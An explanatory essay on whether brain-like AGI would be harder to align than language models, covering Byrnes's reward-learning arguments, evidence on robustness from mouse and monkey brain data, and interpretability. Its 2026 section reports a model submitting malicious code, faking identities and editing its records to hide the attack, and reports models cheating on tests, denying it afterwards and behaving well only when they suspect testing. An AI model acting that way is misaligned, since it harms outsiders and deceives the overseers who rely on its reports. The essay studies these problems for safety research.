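Copying the brain may also make the machine more likely to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that if a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial ones that worked the same way, the person's experience would plausibly continue. His argument supports consciousness in an accurate emulation more strongly than in neuromorphic AGI, which would leave out most of what individual neurons do. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be conscious whatever drives it has, even if its makers try to prevent it, and *Sentience Quest* aims to create sentience deliberately. If such a machine could suffer, some useful safety tests might be cruel, such as convincing it that it is about to die to see whether it turns on people. Deleting a copy with bad motives might be a kind of killing. Even if the machine felt nothing, people may object when a company tries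 to shut it down, since Byrnes thinks many will care about AIs that have charm and expressive faces.

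## Would it be harder to align than a language model?

Byrnes thinks so, by a wide margin, because the two kinds of system get their abilities in different ways. An LLM becomes competent mostly by imitating people, and it picks up a good deal of human decency in the process. A brain-like AGI would become competent by pursuing reward, and it would care only about what the reward had taught it to care about. He makes this case at length in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and more briefly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In outline:

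1. An AI that founds a successful company isn't choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI copies what skilled people do, or it wants some outcome and searches for actions that lead there.
3. An AI that copies people will mostly be about as decent as they are.
4. An AI that searches will by default use any means available, including lying to people.
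5. A brain-like AGI would be of the searching kind. Its wants would come from a reward function that programmers had written, and the reward function would have loopholes.
6. A capable planner would find the loopholes and hide what it was doing from anyone who might stop it.

Byrnes expects this unless somebody invents a better kind of reward function, which he is trying to do with Sympathy and Approval Reward.

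### What each system learns from people

When the next letter in an LLM's training text is "a", training adjusts the model's weights to make "a" a more likely output in that place. This turns what the model observes directly into what it does. Byrnes says nothing like this happens in a brain. A brain predicts a friend's words as sounds arriving at the ear, but it speaks by sending commands to the muscles of the mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. People do imitate each other, but only because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

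Watching people therefore gives a reward learner facts but no new values. Byrnes imagines someone with no social drives who sees a man standing in a queue. She learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds him being in it, but she will join only if she already wants ice cream. Similarly, a brain-like AGI could read everything people have written about honesty and learn when honesty helps it get what it wants, without coming to value honesty itself.

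Byrnes credits imitation with about 99% of what the LLMs of 2025 could do, and gives a rough example. A model's chance of producing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after training to imitate text, 1% after training on people's ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. One way to divide the credit is to count how often the chance doubles. It doubles about 156 times to reach 0.1% and about 8 more times to reach 30%, so imitation gets 95% of the credit. These figures are guesses, and the last 8 doublings turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds. Byrnes accepts that imitation's share could shrink as companies do more reinforcement learning, and says people should then worry more about LLMs.

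Byrnes divides an LLM's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into treachery given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and nonsense. Suppose these make up 60%, 1% and 39% of its behaviour after training on text. Developers then have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the better ones. This can remove the rudeness and nonsense, but the raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so their ratio stays at 60 to 1 and about 98% of the remaining behaviour is lasting niceness. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects this to increase treachery. A brain-like AGI would never have the initial 60% of lasting niceness.

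### Rewards with loopholes

Specification gaming means scoring well by the reward rule as written while doing something its designers didn't want. In OpenAI's early days, according to Transformer, researchers watched agents steer boats in a racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the boats to finish the race, but the agents drove in circles, collecting points. As an invented example, suppose the course has 40 targets worth a point each and takes two minutes to complete. A boat circling three targets that reappear every five seconds would score 72 points in the same two minutes, more than it would get by finishing the course.

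Many people stopped worrying about this once LLMs could follow instructions with common sense. Byrnes expects the problem to return, because programmers would write a brain-like AGI's reward function in code, and that code would shape what the AGI wanted regardless of what they had meant. He calls powerful reward learners "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a harmless-sounding aim into one they pursue regardless of the consequences.

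Penalties don't solve the problem, because programmers can only penalise what they detect. Suppose a lie gains the system 1 point, and the programmers catch 95% of lies and take off 10 points for each one they catch. A lie then loses the system 8.5 points on average, so a simple learner stops lying. A cleverer one works out which lies nobody will catch and tells only those. Byrnes thinks any reward based only on outward behaviour fails to distinguish behaving well from not getting caught.

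Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the reward rule may be fine but the system learns a goal that matched it only in training. The kind of planner Byrnes describes chooses between plans using its critic, which predicts how good things will be, because the reward arrives only after it acts. For example, a hospital robot might get a reward whenever a patient takes her medicine. If every successful round ended with an empty trolley, the critic could learn to assign a high value to an empty trolley. It would then give a high score to a plan to tip the medicine into a bin, even though that plan would earn no reward.

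Developers could instead train a network on examples of good and bad conduct and use its verdicts as the reward. LLM companies do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the chance that the trained model gives an answer y is proportional to

P₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Here P₀(y) is the probability that the original model would give answer y, R(y) is the score the network gives that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a helpful answer 30% of the time, an unhelpful one 70% of the time, and, once in a billion times, gibberish that the network mistakenly scores highly. The network scores these answers 1, 0 and 5. With β at 0.5, the probability of the helpful answer rises to 76% and that of the gibberish stays below one in 100,000. With β at 0.1, the model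 gives gibberish almost every time.

Gentle training works on an LLM because the model can already produce good behaviour, which training then selects. A brain-like AGI would start out without competent behaviour to select. If a useful plan began with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, gentle training would leave it about that unlikely, so the developers would have to optimise hard. Optimising an LLM that hard makes it print repetitive nonsense such as "bean bean bean". Byrnes thinks a learner powerful enough to plan a moon landing would instead become a capable agent with strange goals.

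### Did we dodge a bullet?

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, similarly told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". LLMs trained on a huge sample of human writing seem to inherit roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" when the industry built its products on LLMs instead of reward learners that started from nothing.

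Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI well trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. Since a well-trained imitator should be hard to distinguish from a person, they think it would be very unlikely to do both.

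Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that something dangerous could develop inside an imitator. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the idea that predicting people well may require decisions about what to think about next. A part of the network might make those decisions in pursuit of accurate predictions, realise that controlling the world would help, and try to take it over. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. It may know a lot about the Earth, since it has to predict people who live there, but to plan a takeover it would also need a theory of how its choices could affect the Earth. Nothing in its experience would have given it one. A simpler theory, in which its choices affect only the present calculation, fits everything it has seen.

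This is a good reply to a rather speculative argument. But the simple case for imitators has a weakness, because a system can imitate people very well in ordinary situations and badly in unusual ones. For example, nobody has written down what a typical person would do if she existed as a million fast copies running a country's power grid. Byrnes also points out that LLMs don't always generalise as people do, citing the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

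He still agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default. But he doubts that they can go far beyond what people already know, and expects companies to keep working until they have AI that can. Either a new kind of AI will replace LLMs, or somebody will change LLMs so that most of their ability comes from pursuing outcomes. He thinks the protection that came from imitation would disappear in both cases.

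Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* that the change would probably be gradual. He sees LLMs and reward learners such as MuZero as types of machine learning, and expects engineers to use an LLM as one component of any new system. Weaker versions would come before dangerous ones, and he thinks methods such as RLHF would carry over. The RLHF formula gives some reason to doubt that these methods would carry over. An LLM could judge a brain-like AGI's conduct, but the AGI would then learn to satisfy the judge, including in ways that nobody intended. Greenblatt's point about weaker versions is stronger, because developers could learn a lot from a reward learner that gamed its rules before it was clever enough to hide what it was doing.

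### When the test results go out of date

Developers usually test an LLM before release and then freeze its weights, so every customer uses the tested model. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, and even reading a newspaper would change it slightly, so test results would only apply to the system as it was when tested. Byrnes thinks it could start with good intentions and lose them as it discovered new options and new ways of understanding its situation.

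Suppose a company tests such an AGI, finds nothing wrong and sells a thousand copies, each of which learns from different work. If each copy has a 1% chance per month of developing goals that the company would have rejected, about ten will have such goals after a month and about 450 after five years. The company could retest every copy each night, which is easier with software than with people. But the tests would cost money, and a copy with such goals could pass if it had learned to recognise the tests.

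Learning on the job can also correct some errors. If the hospital robot tips its trolley into the bin, it gets no reward, its critic adjusts, and it is less likely to do the same again. Byrnes therefore thinks that researchers who are used to frozen models overestimate goal misgeneralisation in a system that keeps learning. He makes two exceptions. Some actions, such as rewriting one's own reward function, are irreversible, so the lesson comes too late. A system may also avoid experiences that would change its goals, much as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Correction only brings the robot's goals closer to its reward function as written, so it would make any loophole there more attractive.

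Continual learning also makes supervision harder. Many researchers hope to use a weaker but trusted AI to check a stronger one, perhaps by inspecting one decision in a thousand. Byrnes imagines a strong AI that has spent six months building a company. Each decision depends on what it has learned about the customers and the market, none of which the checker knows. To judge even one decision, the checker would have to repeat most of the six months' work. That would expose it to the same new ideas that might have changed the first AI's goals, so Byrnes would gradually stop trusting the checker too.

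LLMs have this problem too. LLM agents can already add to their memory and tools as they work, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) looks at how they can go wrong as they do so, which it calls "mis-evolution". If companies give LLMs a more thorough form of continual learning, the problem will get worse for them.

To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world, leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and opening it to find new sciences and industries. For that to happen, something inside must have selected which new ideas to keep. He argues that it would have to keep the ones that achieved results, because errors would otherwise pile up. The influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

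A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* questioned whether selecting ideas by their results had to be ruthless. People do this too, and their social instincts restrain them. If an LLM has absorbed something like those instincts, it might use them when it decides what to learn next. Byrnes returned to his argument that imitating people can't teach an LLM to keep learning as they do. That argument concerns whether an LLM could learn this way. It doesn't show that decent values would wear away in a system that could, though the commenter guessed that they probably would unless its builders were very careful or very lucky.

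### What LLMs did in 2026

The comparison so far has treated LLMs as fairly well behaved, but in July 2026 one of them attacked a public software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the open internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

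Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

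Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might simply not have realised that the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. They started just before the model submitted the code, and edited its notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25.

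Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of bad argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They say their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training.

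If their suspicion is correct, the incident is close to what Byrnes predicted. The model could recognise the harm when asked, as his sociopaths could answer quiz questions about justice, but that knowledge didn't control what it did. Another possible explanation is that the model was imitating the hackers it had read about. That would explain the fake identities, but it doesn't explain as well why the model ignored a direct warning.

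Cheating on ordinary tasks is more common than attacks on strangers. The safety company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios and measured how often they exploited loopholes instead of doing the work, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often pick up the habit in training, when passing a check earns the reward whether or not they have done the work.

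Other tests give different figures. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest chance of cheating, at 11%, and the next-lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In AISI's hacking tests, with 475 runs for each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* also reports that most of the models did not admit wrongdoing when asked afterwards. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because its detection program can miss cheating.

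These results narrow the gap between LLMs and brain-like AGI for the reason Byrnes gave in 2025, when he wrote that reinforcement learning would make LLMs more competent but somewhat less honest. If companies keep adding it, LLMs will become more and more like the brain-like AGI he fears.

The range of the results is harder for Byrnes to explain. The leading companies all appear to use a lot of reinforcement learning, yet Gray Swan's rates differ by a factor of nearly 80. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's view that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how much a model cheats. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a further test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. Byrnes had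 allowed that developers might find ways to lose less honesty for each gain in competence, and they seem to have found some quickly.

That improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it has learned to avoid getting caught. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall comes from better values and how much from recognising the test.

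LLMs are probably still easier to align than a reward learner that starts from nothing. They begin with a broad range of decent behaviour that developers can select from, and developers can go back to an earlier version when training goes wrong. But this advantage depends on how companies train LLMs now, and it becomes less secure as they use more reinforcement learning.

### People learn from reward too

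On Byrnes's account, the human brain is a reward learner, and most people turn out reasonably honest and kind. One could take this as evidence that reward learning is fairly safe if parents and teachers do their part. Byrnes answers that people turn out this way only because evolution gave them social drives. He finds it almost as odd to credit parents with their children's kindness as with their children's four-chambered hearts.

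Byrnes also warns against assuming that good habits automatically carry over to other situations. If cooperating is in an agent's own interest in 95% of situations, people tend to expect it to cooperate in the other 5% too, because a person with ordinary social drives usually would. An agent without those drives has no reason to. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy and mostly taught them to fake it better.

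Byrnes seems right that the human example depends on the drives. But it also shows that a reward learner with suitable drives can be decent, so the problem has at least one solution. He guesses that human compassion and respect for norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about solving the technical problem, partly because programmers will get to write an AGI's drives directly.

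Another objection is that people absorb much of their culture without any reward. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* drew on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that many of our mental skills are "cognitive gadgets" we get from other people. The commenter's example was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Babies might pick this up because everyone around them takes it for granted, and they might pick up kindness the same way.

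Byrnes doubted the example, since no child has ever grown up among adults who thought otherwise, and he cited a study in which newly hatched chicks behaved as if they understood object permanence without having met another animal. He also denied that kindness could be a default assumption, because people in every culture know they could be cruel or dishonest instead, and what they choose depends on what they want. The commenter accepted most of this but still thought early imitation might help shape a person's drives.

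Byrnes's second reply is weaker than his first, because people who know they could be cruel may still have a habit of kindness that formed without reward. But even if children do absorb kindness, they do it through some mechanism in the brain, which engineers would have to find and copy. Byrnes's short list of the parts an intelligent machine needs doesn't include such a mechanism.

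## Does copying the brain make AI more robust or easier to inspect?

Engineers could also copy parts of the brain for reasons unrelated to motives. Brains cope well with unfamiliar situations, and scientists already know something about how they are organised. Mineault and colleagues make the fullest case for using these advantages. Their roadmap sorts the possible benefits under three aims, which DeepMind researchers set out in 2018. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected input, as a self-driving car would if it recognised a stop sign in fog. Specification means doing what people meant, not just what they said, so the car wouldn't take a request to hurry as permission to drive on the pavement. Assurance means that people can check how the system works, which would let the car's engineers find out why it had braked.

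In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues propose copying selected good human traits, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate and understand other minds, and leaving out the bad ones. People fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of a whole person would presumably do the same. The proposal works only if the good traits can be separated from the bad ones. This is probably possible for vision, since an engineer can put a copied piece of the visual system into an ordinary network and test it there. It is less clear for cooperation, because people may use the same abilities to understand a friend and to deceive one.

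The roadmap evaluates eight proposals by how much they could improve safety and how feasible they are. It mentions that workshop participants judged brain emulation potentially the most useful neuroscience project for AI safety but also the least feasible. Mineault and colleagues think that good models of the visual areas of mice and monkeys are within reach of current technology, but that inferring a person's reward function faces several unsolved problems. Most experiments so far have been about vision.

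### How to fool an image network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, to make an AI system get it wrong. The roadmap shows a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network confidently labels a microwave, after changes too small for a person to notice. In mathematical terms, the attacker starts with an image x and looks for a change d that makes the network misclassify x + d, subject to the limit

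|dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is a small number.

A toy network shows why tiny changes to an image can change a network's answer. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "dog" if the score is above zero. A photograph scores 0.2. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.003 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.3, to −0.1, and the network no longer answers "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.003.

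The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network while it is learning and train it to classify them correctly. This helps, but it takes a lot of computing. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, took about as much computing to train as the language model GPT-3.5, and people still did better than those networks. Attackers have also fooled LLMs and a Go program that plays better than any human.

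One explanation for the gap is that networks rely on features that people ignore. In a particular set of photographs, a faint texture may predict "dog" as reliably as the shape of the ears does. A network trained only to classify those photographs correctly may therefore rely on the texture, which is much easier to tamper with. Animals may have evolved to rely on features that stay reliable when conditions change. If so, a network that represented images as an animal does might be harder to fool.

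### Borrowing from mice and monkeys

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tested this idea with mice. They showed the animals 5,100 grey photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. Single responses were too noisy to use directly, so they first trained a small network to predict them. From the predictions they calculated how similar the mouse's responses were to each pair of images. They then trained an ordinary image network on two goals at once:

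total loss = classification error + α × mismatch with the mouse

The second term penalised the network for representing two images as similar when the mouse's neurons responded to them differently, or the reverse. The number α set the weight of this penalty.

When Li and colleagues added heavy random noise to the test images, the mouse-guided network got about 50% right and an ordinary one about 20%. The gain against deliberate attacks was much smaller. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the typical change per pixel needed to fool the network rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034. Shuffling the table of mouse similarities, so that it no longer matched the images, still raised the figure to 0.0030, more than half of the gain. An adversarially trained network reached 0.029, over eight times the mouse-guided figure. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training works less well against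 kinds of attack not used in the training, while their method used no attacks at all.

*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) later kept the same kind of penalty but calculated the similarities from the images' pixels instead of mouse brain recordings, and this also made networks more robust. The principle came from an experiment on the brain, but using it might not require neural recordings.

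In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with a simulation of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The simulation had fixed filters that respond to edges, imitations of V1's simple and complex cells, and random noise like that of real neurons. According to figures collected by Mineault and colleagues, this raised a standard network's accuracy under strong attack by 37.1 percentage points. The biological details seem to matter, since *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that the benefit depends on how well the simulated cells match real ones.

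In 2022 Dapello and colleagues fitted a network to recordings from 188 neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a later area that helps recognise objects, made while monkeys viewed 2,880 images. Accuracy under attack rose by 20.9 points on images of the same kind and by 11.1 points on photographs from a different collection. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 and 0.002 respectively. Even the ordinary network in the mouse study typically withstood larger changes, though the networks and images were different. Recordings from outside the skull have helped less. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, a 2024 study that used human EEG, found the small, consistent improvement its title describes.

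The most detailed recent version comes from Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They put a simulation of the retina and of the relay station between the eye and the cortex in front of the simulated V1. One of its steps imitates how the eye adapts to light:

output = x^γ / (x^γ + m^γ) − ½

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, m is the average brightness of the image, and γ controls how sharply the output responds. With γ = 1, a pixel of 0.6 in an image that averages 0.3 gives 0.6/0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.17. Halving the light lowers the pixel to 0.3 and the average to 0.15, but the output is still about 0.17, so the rest of the network doesn't have to learn to handle dim images separately.

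Piper and colleagues averaged accuracy over attacks, corruptions such as blur and bad weather, and changes of style such as sketches and cartoons. Their network beat the ordinary one by 8.5% on this measure and was about as accurate on clean images. When they also trained it on artificially altered pictures, it was 7.3% better than an ordinary network trained on the same pictures, so copying biology added a benefit beyond that of a good conventional method. This is better evidence than a comparison with an undefended network, which is what most earlier studies offered.

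Part of the gain from these front ends may come from their noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) also finds that variability like that of real neurons makes artificial networks more robust. But engineers can add noise without studying neurons, and by 2018 some were defending networks against attacks by adding noise at a level learned during training.

### Does a robust network resemble a brain?

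If brains are robust because of how they represent images, the most robust networks should also be the most brain-like. A 2025 contest, described by its organisers in *Mouse vs. AI* (2025), tested both properties. Mice searched for a target in a virtual world while researchers recorded over 19,000 neurons in their visual cortex, and competitors trained artificial agents to do the same search. One prize was for finding the target in conditions the agents hadn't practised, such as fog, and the other was for predicting the activity of the mice's neurons.

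Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* that they won both prizes with two very different networks. The robust one had only two layers for processing images and succeeded in 94% of runs in altered conditions, compared with 51% for a 24-layer network. A step that rescaled the brightness of the input, much as the eye does, accounted for 6 of those 94 points. The network that best predicted the mouse's neurons had 16 such layers and over twelve times as many adjustable numbers. These results come from one team and one task, and a larger network has more internal signals from which to predict neurons, whether or not it works like a mouse's brain. Still, they are a reason to doubt that engineers can make a system robust simply by raising its brain-similarity score.

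Other comparisons disagree with each other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with the visual cortex of macaques and found that they resembled it no more closely than ordinary networks did. The nine closely resembled one another, so adversarial training may have led them to a shared solution that differs from the monkeys'. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans of four people and found that robust networks respond to small changes in an image in a more brain-like way than standard networks do. Both could be right, because a network can react to small changes as a brain does and still organise its categories differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) similarly concludes that a network can resist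 attacks without sorting things as people do.

The brain's neurons may also offer less robustness to copy than people assume. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that adversarially trained networks are already as robust as the corresponding neurons in the brain. If so, people's resistance to adversarial attacks must come partly from something that recordings of those neurons don't capture.

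### How much brain data would a real gain need?

Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the best result that brain data could give. They used an adversarially trained network in place of the brain, because they could record all its activity without error. They then trained student networks on a simple digit-recognition task. With the smallest training set, a student that learned only from the teacher's answers got 45% right under attack. A student that also had to match the teacher's internal activity got 62%, although it was never trained on altered images. A student trained adversarially got 68%.

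Matching the teacher therefore gave about three-quarters of the benefit of adversarial training. Doing both added at most one more percentage point. That could still be worth having, since Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining one point otherwise takes about twice the computing power. But when they repeated the test on photographs and added noise to the teacher's recorded activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

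Real recordings are noisy, so the noise has to be removed first, and a digital twin of the visual system could do that. The roadmap combines results from ten studies to estimate how much recording a good twin needs. Accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve:

share of predictable activity explained = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + c))

Here t is the recording time, and a and c are numbers fitted to each brain area. To explain 80% of the predictable activity, researchers would need about 3 hours of recording in the macaque's V1, 8 hours in the mouse's, and 26 hours in the macaque's V4, a later visual area. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most 3 or 4 hours.

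Pooling data helps a lot, because the part of a twin that needs the most data can learn from many animals. In one study, a twin trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to perform as well as a twin trained on that mouse alone would with 76 minutes.

These estimates cover ordinary images, and an accurate twin of V1 won't necessarily resist attacks. Mineault and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a network only to imitate neural data on a large scale and then attacked it. They also point out that researchers have rarely measured how neurons respond to adversarial images, the data a robust twin would need most. The estimated hours of recording are therefore a minimum for testing the idea properly, and nobody yet knows how much data a twin would need to beat adversarial training.

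### Learning from people's brains

Brain data might also help with specification. When a person labels a photograph or rates an answer, a developer learns what the person decided but not how. A network can learn to make the same decisions by a flawed method and then fail in a new situation. Mineault and colleagues suggest fine-tuning AI on recordings of people's brain activity as they decide, so that the network also learns something about how they decide.

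The clearest measured effect is on speech models. In 2024 Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of them on fMRI scans (which track blood flow in the brain) of people listening to stories. The models then relied less on low-level features of the sound and did better at tasks that involve meaning, such as recognising speech and predicting what type of sentence they were hearing. These changes made the models more useful but not better behaved. Researchers also fine-tuned LLMs on scans of people making moral decisions, a test closer to alignment, and found no effect. The roadmap suggests there may have been too little data.

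Asking people directly may work better. In one experiment, people judged which images in a set of three were most alike. Researchers trained a network on the answers, used it to produce many more such judgments, and fine-tuned image models on the results. The models needed fewer examples to learn a new category and performed better on unfamiliar pictures. In another experiment, volunteers clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Networks trained to focus on the same parts relied less on fine detail and became harder to fool.

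Brain scanning has to compete with these methods on cost. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that people's visible behaviour conveys at most about 10 bits of information per second, while the best rate they found for fMRI was about 7. Electrodes implanted in the brain reached 13, but they require surgery. Scans are also noisy, so a project would need at least tens of hours from each person. One project has recorded people watching six seasons of *Friends*, about 50 hours in all. Given these limits, brain data makes sense mainly for things that people can't explain or demonstrate, such as how a driver senses that a pedestrian is about to step out.

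### Working out what the brain rewards

A more ambitious idea is to find the quantities that the brain learns to reduce (its loss functions) or increase (its rewards). Developers could then copy the ones they wanted. Mineault and colleagues imagine keeping the drives that make people cautious and sociable and discarding aggression and the desire for power. This resembles Byrnes's plan for social drives, but he starts by asking what a circuit for sympathy would have to do, whereas they would infer the loss functions from data.

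One method is to train networks on many different tasks and see which network best predicts brain recordings. If a network trained to predict the next word matched the brain's language areas best, one might conclude that those areas predict words too. But networks trained on very different tasks can match the brain equally well. A network trained to translate German into English predicted the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts as well as a next-word predictor did, though the listeners spoke only English. In vision, scores on nine standard comparisons with the brain barely improved in the six years before the roadmap, even as the networks got much better.

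Another method works backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons report the prediction error δ, the equation from the rat's maze can be rearranged to give the reward:

r = δ − γV(next situation) + V(last situation)

Suppose nothing follows the reward, so that V(next situation) is zero, and a researcher measures a prediction error of δ = 0.4. If the animal had expected 0.6, the reward was worth 1. If it had expected 0.1, the same measurement implies a reward of 0.5. So the researcher has to know what the animal expected, which is also hidden in its brain. The calculation is harder outside the laboratory, because a person has many drives at once, most of them fade as she satisfies them, and they change as she grows older.

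Birdsong learning is the best-understood case of a reward more complicated than food. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out better or worse than expected. Researchers have traced part of the path from the memory of the song to these neurons. So at least one animal can turn a learned standard into a reward, which is roughly what a person would have to do to care about honesty. Nobody has traced a comparable path for honesty in people, so there is not yet a formula to copy into an AI and test.

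In the roadmap's section on evolution, Anthony Zador proposes training AI on a sequence of tasks that follows the history of animal intelligence, from moving towards food to using language, instead of reading the functions out of the brain. At each stage, developers would pass on the system's skills in compressed form, like a genome. Zador hopes people could "domesticate" the resulting AI, as they did dogs, because it would share our basic ways of dealing with the world. But wolves share those too, and people still had to breed them selectively for generations before they were safe to keep in the house. The shared history may make domestication possible but still leave developers with the task of making the AI safe.

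### Would a copied brain be easier to read?

Some people expect a brain-like AGI to be easier to inspect than an LLM because engineers could compare its parts with circuits that neuroscientists already understand. Areas of the brain form a hierarchy, and neurons that respond to similar things often lie close together, which might make a copy easier to map. Like any artificial network, the copy would also be much easier to study than a brain.

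Comparisons with biology have already helped researchers understand ordinary neural networks. In one image network, they found a family of units that seemed to detect curves at different angles. They tested these units with drawn curves, as neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex, and then hand-wrote a replacement circuit that reproduced most of what the original did. Jonas and Kording wanted this kind of understanding of the microprocessor.

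But this advantage would probably be greatest where it matters least for safety. Edge and curve detectors are similar from one brain to the next. If Byrnes is right, though, learned concepts such as debt have no fixed place in the cortex, so an atlas of the human brain would not show where a particular AGI stores its plans. The innate drives would be in a known place, but programmers would have written them and could read the code without help from neuroscience.

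Byrnes has met many people who think interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, will make brain-like AGI safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he gives four reasons for not relying on it:

1. Some knowledge may resist description. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of small habits of judgment that she couldn't put into words, and perhaps nobody else could either.
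2. There would be millions of entries in the AGI's model of the world. Even if careful study could explain any one of them, somebody would have to do it millions of times.
3. The AGI would keep learning, so its knowledge and desires would change after each inspection.
4. A company that kept stopping its AGI to inspect it would fall behind a careless competitor that didn't.

He thinks it doesn't matter whether an LLM would be even harder to read, because all four problems would remain either way. He still supports the research and would use it as one part of a plan.

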